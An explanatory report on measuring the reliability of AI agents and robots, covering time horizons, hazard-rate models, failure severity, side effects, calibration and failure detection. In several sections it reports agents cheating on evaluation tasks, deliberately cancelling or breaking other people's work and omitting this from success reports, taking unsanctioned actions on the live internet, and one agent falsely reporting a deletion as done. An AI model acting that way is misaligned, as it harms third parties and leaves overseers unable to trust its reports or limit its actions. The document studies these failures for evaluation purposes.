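METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The first row is the most relevant to someone who wants the work done, since a program that passes only because the model saw the answers may be worthless. It still isn't a pure measure of ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, and METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.

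### Does the hazard rate stay constant?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler account of METR's earlier data, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length increased by a fixed amount. This half-life is the 50% horizon. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

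A constant hazard rate fixes the horizon at every other success rate:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Under this formula, an agent's time horizon at 80% success is about a third of its 50% horizon, falling to a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, compared with the 19 minutes the formula predicts at 80%. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

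People did not fit the pattern. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, 12 hours is eight half-lives, which would leave 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours, so the contrast is stronger than he states.)

Gus Hamilton then analysed the METR data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change:

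S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

In this formula, λ is a time that sets the scale, and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, as in a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, so the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles. The estimate for people was 0.37. Newer models had longer horizons but similar values of k.

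Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he writes that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because the extra parameter, k, was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it.

METR's data can't establish that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because they record whether an agent passed tasks of different lengths, not when a trial failed. Ord's first paper also pointed out that a mixture of tasks can produce a falling hazard rate on its own. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 50% chance of failure per hour and the other half 5%. In the first hour, 27.5% of trials fail. The trials that remain are mostly on the easier tasks, so only 20.5% of them fail in the second hour,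 and 14.8% of those still running fail in the third, although no agent has improved. METR found that GPT-5 always passed some tasks of a given length and always failed others, which makes such a mixture likely.

OpenAI's records of its own research work show a similar pattern. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a success rate of 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the typical lengths are 3 and 6 hours, a constant hazard rate would mean a success rate of 21% on the longer tasks, because doubling the length squares the success rate. The reported rates imply a k of about 0.44. However, employees choose which tasks to delegate, so the longer ones may suit agents better.

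The same figures are a reason not to read METR's horizons as forecasts for ordinary work. Agents inside OpenAI fail more than half of two-to-four-hour jobs, so their horizon there is far shorter than a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical commentary, reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

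### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and a company wants to give it only tasks that it will complete 99% of the time. With a constant hazard rate, the limit is

10 hours × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) ≈ 8.7 minutes

For the Weibull curve, the ratio of logarithms has to be raised to the power 1/k. With k = 0.6 that gives

10 hours × (0.0145)^(1/0.6) ≈ 31 seconds

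The third candidate is METR's own curve, the log-logistic. Ord reports that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's, or about 10 minutes here. He says it also fits the data slightly better, but he still leans towards the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data.

However, the factor of 20 depends on how steep each curve is. The table includes one log-logistic curve with that gap and another that matches the Weibull curve at 80%.

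| Curve (50% horizon of 10 hours) | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 13 min | 8.7 min | 25% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 31 s | 35% |
| Log-logistic, 20 times the Weibull figure at 99% | 2 h 56 min | 10 min | 31% |
| Log-logistic, matched to Weibull at 80% | 1 h 31 min | 69 s | 38% |

If the two kinds of curve agree on the 50% and 80% horizons, their 99% horizons differ only about twofold. A good measurement of the 80% horizon would therefore remove much of the disagreement, provided one of these shapes is right. That is hard to check, because the Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve did similarly well when METR tested how well various curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

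METR reports horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%. In a January post, it estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. An agent that fails 1% of the time would fail only about three of them, and a less varied set might not include the kind of task it fails. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Almost none could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

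Failures on easy tasks distort the horizons that METR publishes. Its curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the fitted slope shallower. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. Extending both fits to 99% gives a horizon of about 19 seconds for the real results and nearly 4 minutes for the altered ones. This twelvefold difference comes entirely from the tasks under 15 minutes.

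The data support the claim that the 99% horizon is a tiny fraction of the 50% horizon, but they don't support any particular value for it. They provide even less evidence about the 99.9% horizon. A company whose jobs take five minutes would learn more from a few hundred trials of those jobs than from any curve fitted to day-long tasks.

### Running without a break

METR's trials end when the task ends, but a system running a shop or canteen has to keep working. An error it makes on the first day can still be doing damage on the tenth.

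Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, tests agents on a long task, running a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee, orders stock and sets prices. These steps are simple, but one trial can run to more than 20 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful model in the original test, averaged about $2,200 at the end of its five trials. In its worst trial, it ended with $476, less than it started with.

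Every model's performance collapsed in some trials. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then get stuck in a loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses had no clear connection with when the model's memory for recent text filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them. Those models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of how current ones perform. The pattern of failure still matters, because a trial that collapses early and never recovers is much worse for the owner than one with the same number of separate, harmless mistakes.

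Robot work often consists of short jobs repeated many times. Dyna Robotics reported in 2025 that its policy DYNA-1 had folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate of 99.4% and no interventions (human actions to correct, stop or rescue the robot). That is about five bad folds, or one every five hours. With so few failures, the 95% interval for the mean time between bad folds runs from about 2 to 15 hours. The mean time between interventions can't be calculated, since there weren't any.

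The napkin test is more like METR's 1,000 maths problems than like a 24-hour task. The policy starts afresh with each napkin, about every 100 seconds, and a bad fold does not spoil the next one. Running the test for a full day can also expose the effects of heat, wear, changing daylight or a slowly shifting camera. Detecting these effects requires the times of the failures, not just the total. Five bad folds spread over the day suggest a steady hazard rate, while five in the last two hours suggest that the rate is rising and that the robot should be checked before a second day.

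Self-driving cars are the main case where mean time between failures is already an established measure. In its 2025 comparison, METR used it for Tesla's driver-assistance software and estimated that performance doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in software and reasoning. A single trend for all of AI would therefore have been a poor guide to how soon a robot or vehicle could run for a given time without failing.

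## The severity of failures

Mean time between failures counts every failure the same, but two systems that fail equally often can do very different amounts of harm. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each with a success rate of 80%. One sometimes misnames a folder or misfiles a document, which someone can correct in seconds. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct.

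### Expected harm

To measure this difference, an evaluator first lists rules that the system must not break, such as "never refund more than the customer paid". The violation rate is the share of trials in which the system breaks at least one rule. Severity given a violation is the average harm in those trials, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trials without a violation add no harm, so

expected harm per trial = violation rate × severity given a violation

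Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. A trial with several violations gets the weight of the most severe one. Their safety score is 1 minus the expected harm.

Suppose Agent C commits only minor violations, in 10% of trials, while Agent D commits only severe ones, in 2.5%. The expected harm is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 for Agent C and 0.025 × 1.0 = 0.025 for Agent D, so both have a safety score of 0.975. In 1,000 refund requests, Agent C might get the amount wrong by a few cents 100 times, while Agent D might send 25 refunds to strangers.

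The two agents tie only because the weights make a severe violation four times as bad as a minor one. If a minor violation costs the shop $5 and a severe one $5,000, the expected cost per request is 50 cents for Agent C and $125 for Agent D.

Weights based on real costs would fix this example, and a large company that can absorb individual losses has good reason to compare systems by expected cost. But an average still allows fewer minor failures to offset new severe ones. Suppose an update to Agent C cuts its minor violations from 10% of trials to 2% but introduces severe violations in 1%. Its expected harm still falls from 0.025 to 0.015. A customer whose refund went to a stranger doesn't benefit from the shop making fewer arithmetic errors elsewhere. A buyer should therefore set a separate limit on severe failures that a system has to meet whatever its average. Rabanser and colleagues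 similarly treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

Such a limit depends on what counts as severe. In the Princeton study, a language model rates each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions label scores of 6 to 8 "high" and give exposed personal data as an example. But when the study converts scores to weights, it labels this range "medium" and gives it a weight of 0.5. Only scores above 8, for errors such as data loss, get the full weight of 1.0. A limit on violations with full weight would therefore leave out many leaks of personal data.

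### Wrong charges and refunds

Rabanser and colleagues measured violations on τ-bench's airline tasks. They used GPT-4o to check the record of each trial for unauthorized changes, wrong transaction amounts, missing identity checks and policy exceptions that a customer had talked the agent into. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare.

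The researchers acknowledge that the judge is a weak point. It also answers two separate prompts, one about broken rules and one about errors of any kind and their severity. Multiplying the two results gives the true expected harm only if both prompts identify the same events. Safety scores also improved for almost all agents when the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, which suggests that some apparent violations came from faults in the benchmark.

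### Correct work that is still unsafe

ShellBench also has safety criteria, which check that the agent took no harmful or prohibited steps while working on the task. In one task, the agent has to arrange a clinic appointment. It may use a private calendar entry to choose the time, but it fails a safety criterion if it mentions the entry in its reply to the clinic.

Koc and colleagues found that 15.7% of the 53,100 trials failed at least one safety criterion. Of the 26,151 trials that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) also failed at least one safety criterion. A benchmark that graded only correctness would have passed them.

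| Model | Success rate | Failed a safety criterion, all trials | Failed a safety criterion, correct trials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 24.4% | 20.7% |
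| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 20.6% | 7.9% |

The three most successful models also failed safety criteria least often, but among the rest, success rate does not predict safety well. Gemini 4 Carbon's success rate is within four percentage points of Astra's, yet Gemini failed safety criteria more than twice as often. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeds much less often than Claude Opus 5.5, but its correct work is about half as likely to be unsafe. Part of that difference may arise because a weaker model's correct trials are probably on easier tasks.

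Some of these failures involve no harmful action. A trial that leaves no files fails every criterion, including those on safety, so an agent that does nothing counts as unsafe. Excluding these trials lowers Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of safety failures from 20.6% to 15.8% and Astra's from 9.4% to 9.1%.

Koc and colleagues also point out that some safety criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete. In the 20 tasks they chose for public release, the criterion agents failed most often required a plan to cover a child's school pickup. Of 531 attempts, 422 (79.5%) failed it, and an answer that never mentions the pickup counts as a failure. The researchers judge that omission alone is enough to fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in this set. Other criteria clearly involve a wrong action. In a task about freight bills, 214 of 531 attempts (40.3%) recommended a duplicate or incorrect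 payment.

People who checked a sample of the grader's safety verdicts confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures, so many recorded failures may be false alarms. According to the grader, agents met 94.0% of safety criteria. If the sample were representative, people would have marked about 6.9% of safety criteria as failed, close to the grader's 6.0%. The grader's overall failure rate could then be about right even though it missed about half of the real failures. The 6.9% estimate relies on only three missed failures, so it could easily be far off.

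None of ShellBench's criteria measures harm. A duplicate payment, a leaked calendar entry and a forgotten school pickup each count as one failed trial, which Koc and colleagues say doesn't match the range of real consequences. Calculating expected harm from ShellBench's violation rate would require weighting failures by severity, and those weights could change how the models rank.

### Counting side effects

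Rules can cover only the harm that someone thought of in advance, so evaluators can also compare the whole system before and after a trial and count every change that nobody asked for. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for one kind of side effect, in which an agent disrupts someone else's task to get a resource it needs. In one case, a user asks an agent to book a room for eight people and invite clients, but a recurring team meeting already occupies the only suitable room. The agent cancels that meeting, books the room and reports that the client meeting is arranged.

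The benchmark has 268 such conflicts, over resources such as disk space, graphics processors, file locks and reservations. For each one, the researchers confirmed that the requested task works when the resource is free and runs into problems while the existing task holds it. One program checks whether the agent completed the requested task, and another checks whether the existing task is still working properly.

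Across 17 models, each tested in up to three harnesses, agents completed their task but left the existing one broken in 44.5% of trials. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code.

Failure to notice the conflict explains only part of the disruption. Agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of trials, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered with the existing task. Instructing agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced the overall rate of successful disruption only to 38.2%. Removing their permission to cancel other people's meetings would be a stronger safeguard.

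Xie and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and warn against reading its results as a real-world incident rate. Every trial contains a conflict, whereas most ordinary tasks don't. If one task in 200 contained such a conflict, agents that disrupted other work at the benchmark's average rate would do so in about 0.2% of all tasks.

Evaluators can also count actions that fall outside the limits of the assignment. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 trials in which agents tried to solve cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of the trials, it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the live internet. Scientific American reports that the trials involved seven models and that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with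 no known harm.

The models took at least one unsanctioned action in 8.2% of trials, and about 16 such actions per 100 trials overall. An evaluator should report both rates, because 16 actions in one trial call for a different response than one action in each of 16 trials. The models also differed greatly, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran without its usual filters against misuse, took the other two. Neither rate predicts how often an agent in a shop would take unsanctioned actions, because its job and tools are different.

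### When the agent reports success

A failure usually does more harm if nobody knows about it. If a refund agent pays the wrong amount and reports an error, a clerk can correct one payment. If it reports success, the same fault might affect 200 payments before someone checks the accounts at the end of the month.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file systems and persistent memory. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed it had not. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes one such case. A researcher told an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for this. After repeated demands, it reset its local email program and reported the problem solved. The email was still in the online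 inbox, and Ash had cut off its own access to it.

A grader that relied on Ash's report would have recorded a success, and one that checked only the inbox would have missed the damage to the email program. The study shows that false reports happen with real tools, but it doesn't show how often, because it covers eleven selected cases and some of the researchers were trying to make the agents fail.

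In CLASHBENCH, Xie and colleagues examined trials in which an agent had deliberately disrupted another task and completed its own. In 31.9% of them, the final message reported success without mentioning the conflict or what the agent had done about it. Any mention of either, however vague, counted as disclosure, so the share of users who would have understood what happened could be lower than 68%. The researchers call the omissions "deceptive concealment", but an omission alone doesn't show intent to deceive. The effect on the people whose task was disrupted, such as the team that lost its meeting room, is the same with or without that intent.

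### Physical harm from robots

Engineers judge how badly a robot can injure someone from physical quantities such as contact force and pressure. Contact force is how hard the robot pushes, measured in newtons, and pressure is that force divided by the area of contact. If an arm presses on someone's hand with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag, the pressure is 5 newtons per cm² through a soft pad with an area of 10 cm², but 100 newtons per cm² through the edge of a broken plate with an area of 0.5 cm². The same movement can therefore be harmless or dangerous depending on what the gripper holds.

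The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, treats "collaborative" as a property of the whole application, including the gripper, the object and the workspace, rather than of the arm alone. It also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, which set force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. If a robot traps someone against a surface, the 2016 force limit is 140 newtons for the hand and 65 for the face.

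Speed matters because the energy of a moving arm grows with its square. An arm moving at 1 metre per second has 16 times the energy it has at 0.25 metres per second. Speed also determines how far away a person must be for the robot to stop in time. A simplified version of the calculation is

minimum distance = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d + m

Here v_p is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the system takes to react, t_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, d is how far it moves while stopping, and m is a margin for measurement errors.

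Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety calculations commonly assume. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to stop. With a margin of 20 cm, the minimum distance is 1.09 metres. If the robot instead relies on the policy π0 to detect the person, its reaction time rises to 0.873 seconds because, as described earlier, π0 can act for 0.8 seconds without new images and needs another 73 milliseconds to compute. The minimum distance then rises to 3.1 metres, more than most canteens could keep clear. A separate safety controller with its own sensors avoids this delay and works even if the policy misinterprets its images.

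A controller that limits force and distance can't detect that a cup contains bleach. ASIMOV, a benchmark that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2025, tests whether models recognize such dangers, using scenarios based partly on hospital injury reports. It measures only judgement, so a model could answer every question correctly and still drive a robot arm into someone's hand. A buyer needs results from tests of both judgement and movement.

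Damage to objects is easier to weigh than injury because it has a price. Suppose two robot arms each fail to put away 50 of 1,000 cups. One leaves them on the table, where a person can collect them. The other drops them and breaks $200 worth of crockery, which adds 20 cents to the average cost per cup.

Injuries should be too rare in testing to show which of two robots is safer. Testers can instead count near misses, such as when a robot comes closer to a person than the minimum distance but doesn't touch them. If two robot arms each ran for 500 hours without hurting anyone, but one came too close 40 times and the other four times, that would be good evidence that the second arm keeps its distance better. It would be much weaker evidence that the second arm would cause a tenth as many injuries, because some near misses could have ended worse than others. An arm that slowly moves a sponge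 too close to someone is less dangerous than one that swings a knife past them at full speed, so testers need to record the speed and the object as well as the distance.

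## Whether the system can tell when it will fail

How much harm a failure does also depends on whether someone can step in first. Suppose two refund agents each get 10 of 100 requests wrong. One flags 19 requests as doubtful, including nine of its ten errors, so a clerk can catch those nine by checking only the flagged requests. The other gives no warning, so the clerk would have to check about 90 requests at random to catch as many. Both agents succeed 90% of the time, but the first needs about a fifth as much checking. In other jobs, the person warned might refuse the request or take over the controls.

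### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

An agent can give such a warning by stating its confidence, the probability that its work is right. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. To measure it, an evaluator sorts trials into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of trials:

calibration error = Σ (trials in group / all trials) × |success rate − mean confidence|

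Discrimination is a system's ability to give its successes higher confidence than its failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) gives the standard formula, which counts a tie as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

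The Brier score is the mean squared error of the stated confidence, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it.

Suppose Agents E and F both succeed 70% of the time. Agent E always states 70% confidence. Agent F states 95% whenever it has succeeded and 30% whenever it has failed.

| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
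| Calibration error | 0 | 0.125 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.029 |

Agent E's Brier score is 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk find the 30% that fail. Rabanser and colleagues use a similar pair of agents and describe the second as good at both calibration and discrimination. At this success rate, the second agent is less well calibrated than Agent E, because it always succeeds when it states 95% and always fails when it states 30%, but a clerk would still much prefer it.

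The Brier score also depends on how often the agent succeeds. An agent that always states its own success rate p as its confidence has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70% and 0.0475 at 95%. The score can therefore improve greatly without the agent getting any better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

### What agents state after a task

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, using a single number from 0 to 100. They gave the agent its whole conversation history and prompted it to consider, for example, whether it had met errors or skipped steps. They chose this method because users of commercial models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities.

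Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated customer's replies in τ-bench give the agent a clue about whether it has succeeded, while the difficulties of open-ended web research are harder to anticipate. Errors in the benchmark can also distort these scores, since an agent that is confident in correct work looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved the scores for almost all agents.

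On Princeton University's leaderboard, which combines the two benchmarks, calibration error ranges from 0.07 to 0.64 and AUROC from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent succeeds 80.0% of the time but is tied for the lowest AUROC, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying the 20% of its work that is wrong.

The study's predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score. The most accurate agent scored 0.81, but it would have scored 0.84 if it had always stated 80%, its own success rate. Only three of the 15 agents scored higher than they would have by always stating their own success rate. For the other twelve, the agent's average success rate was a better forecast by this measure than its stated confidence.

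### Asking earlier

A confidence estimate made after a task can prompt a check, but it can't stop a refund that has already gone out. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) therefore collected estimates before, during and after 100 programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model made each estimate. Before the work, it could only read the existing code, and afterwards it reviewed the proposed change.

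| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were heavily overconfident. They ranked tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information beforehand. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but the researchers suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. Estimates made during the work were no better. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as far in trials that succeeded as in trials that failed.

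Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but it lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates more for bad code than for good, though not by enough to rule out chance. Rescaling GPT's original estimates to fit the observed results brought the calibration error down to 0.01. Rescaling of this kind keeps the estimates in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. A company with records of past work can therefore easily correct poor calibration this way, but not poor discrimination.

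*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that three training methods reduced the calibration error of an agent based on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.30 to 0.36. But none clearly improved how well the agent's early confidence separated the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't.

On long tasks, good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole job. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence at each of ten steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes about 60% of jobs. If the errors all fall in the same 5% of jobs, it completes 95%, and if no job contains more than one error, it completes 50%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove the general point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and test four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently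 beat a forecast based only on how many steps had passed. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence late in the tasks.

### When to hand over

A company can let the agent act alone when its confidence is above a threshold and send everything else to a clerk. The following invented numbers are for an agent that gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong.

| Acts alone at a confidence of | Requests done alone | Errors among them | Error rate among them |
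|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 70% or more | 900 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 85% or more | 750 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 95% or more | 500 | 5 | 1% |

Raising the threshold to 95% sends half of the requests to the clerk and removes 95 of the 100 errors, provided the clerk corrects every error in those requests. The lower error rate among the remaining requests comes entirely from discrimination, the agent's tendency to be less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its results, sending half of the requests to the clerk would leave 50 errors among the other 500, the same 10% as before.

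The best threshold depends on what errors and checks cost. If a check costs C and an uncorrected error costs L, a check is worthwhile when the expected loss (1 − confidence) × L is greater than C, which means handing over whenever

confidence < 1 − C/L

If a check costs $2 and an error costs $50, the agent should hand over when its confidence is below 96%. If an error costs $10, it should hand over below 80%. These thresholds assume the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team that lets a code-reviewing agent block changes whenever it is more than 85% confident of a bug. When the agent states 90% confidence, it is right only 55% of the time, so it has held up dozens of good changes. A team with enough past results can avoid this problem by using the error rates in a table like the one above, which requires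 only that higher confidence goes with fewer errors.

### Detecting a robot's failure during the trial

A failure detector has to warn while the robot is still moving, so it computes a score throughout the trial and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of failed trials in which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of successful trials in which it does.

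How useful an alarm is also depends on how often the robot fails. If the robot fails in 20 of 100 trials, a detector that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful trials will give 18 correct alarms and 8 false ones. If an improved policy fails in only 2 of 100, the same detector will give about 2 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Staff may start to ignore the alarms because five in six are false, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

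*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action robot policies such as π0 and OpenVLA. Each time the policy computes its next movements, a small neural network turns the policy's internal features into a failure score in less than a millisecond. The network learns from successful and failed trials of several tasks and is then tested on tasks it has not seen.

Averaged over four simulated tests, the two versions of SAFE had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.77 and 0.78 on unseen ones. The best alternative reached 0.74 on unseen tasks. In a test with a real arm, using 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, one version of SAFE did best and the other roughly tied with a simpler method. All of these AUROCs use the highest score from the whole trial, so a detector gets full credit even if its score rises only after the robot has failed.

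What matters to the person at the stop button is

time left = time of damage − time of alarm − time needed to stop

Papers usually report detection time as the share of the trial that had passed when the alarm came. SAFE averages this over all failed trials and counts a missed failure as 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) averages only over the failures that the detector caught, so the two figures aren't comparable. The second paper also warns that a detector can get a good detection time by raising an alarm immediately in every trial.

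Judging an alarm's timing properly requires marking when each failure began. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) did this frame by frame for simulated trials of three policies. They point out that SAFE is trained with every moment of a failed trial labeled as a failure, including the early part where the robot is doing well, and they show examples of its alarm coming too early or too late. They report that training on their own marks for a selection of trials improved the timing of alarms and the detection of failed trials.

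A detector of this type also can't react faster than the policy it reads. With π0 in the table-clearing setup, up to 0.8 seconds can pass before the detector has a new reading.

### Setting the alarm with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold so that false alarms stay below a stated rate. For each task, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) recorded the highest failure score in each of 19 successful trials and set the threshold at the highest of those 19 scores. If a new successful trial comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks first and sets off a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%. This limit holds regardless of how good the detector is. A limit of 1% would need at least 99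 successful trials.

That 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 trials that the researchers might have collected. For any one set, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the resulting threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states it as a limit on the chance of an alarm at any point in a successful trial. A detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it, so evaluators still have to measure how often the detector catches real failures.

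### Robots that ask for help

A robot given an ambiguous instruction should ask for clarification before it moves. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The paper's method, KnowNo, has a language model list four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and reads the probability the model assigns to each.

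The researchers calibrate the method on 400 examples with known right answers. They choose a cutoff that the right option's probability exceeds in a target share of cases, such as 85%. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the cutoff. If one is left, it acts, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose. With a hypothetical cutoff of 0.2, the robot would ask a person to choose between the plastic bowl, with a probability of 0.55, and the metal one, with 0.35.

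| Physical test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo met its target for choosing the right plan in both tests, but it asked for help in most trials. The guarantee still holds with a weaker language model, though the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, an older model, the kitchen planner still chose correctly 87% of the time, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

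In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee assumes that the arm can carry out whatever action the planner chooses, but real arms sometimes drop things. It also assumes that the model has an accurate description of the objects and that the person answers correctly.

### How changed conditions break the guarantee

All these methods assume that the calibration trials and the new trial are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same conditions. Tasks with several steps make this assumption harder to meet, because what the robot does at one step changes what it faces at the next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences of steps. SAFE sets its threshold using successful trials of familiar tasks and then applies it to unseen tasks, where the formal guarantee no longer holds.

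Even a change in the mix of familiar conditions can break the guarantee. Suppose a canteen robot's failure detector raises false alarms in 2% of successful daytime trials and 32% of successful evening trials, because dim light raises its scores. If a tenth of the calibration trials took place in the evening, the average is 5% and the guarantee holds. If the canteen then moves half of its work to the evening, the rate rises to 17%, although neither the robot nor the detector has changed. An equivalent shift is more dangerous for a robot that asks for help, because the right option may fall below the cutoff more often than planned. If a single wrong option remains, the robot will act on it without asking.

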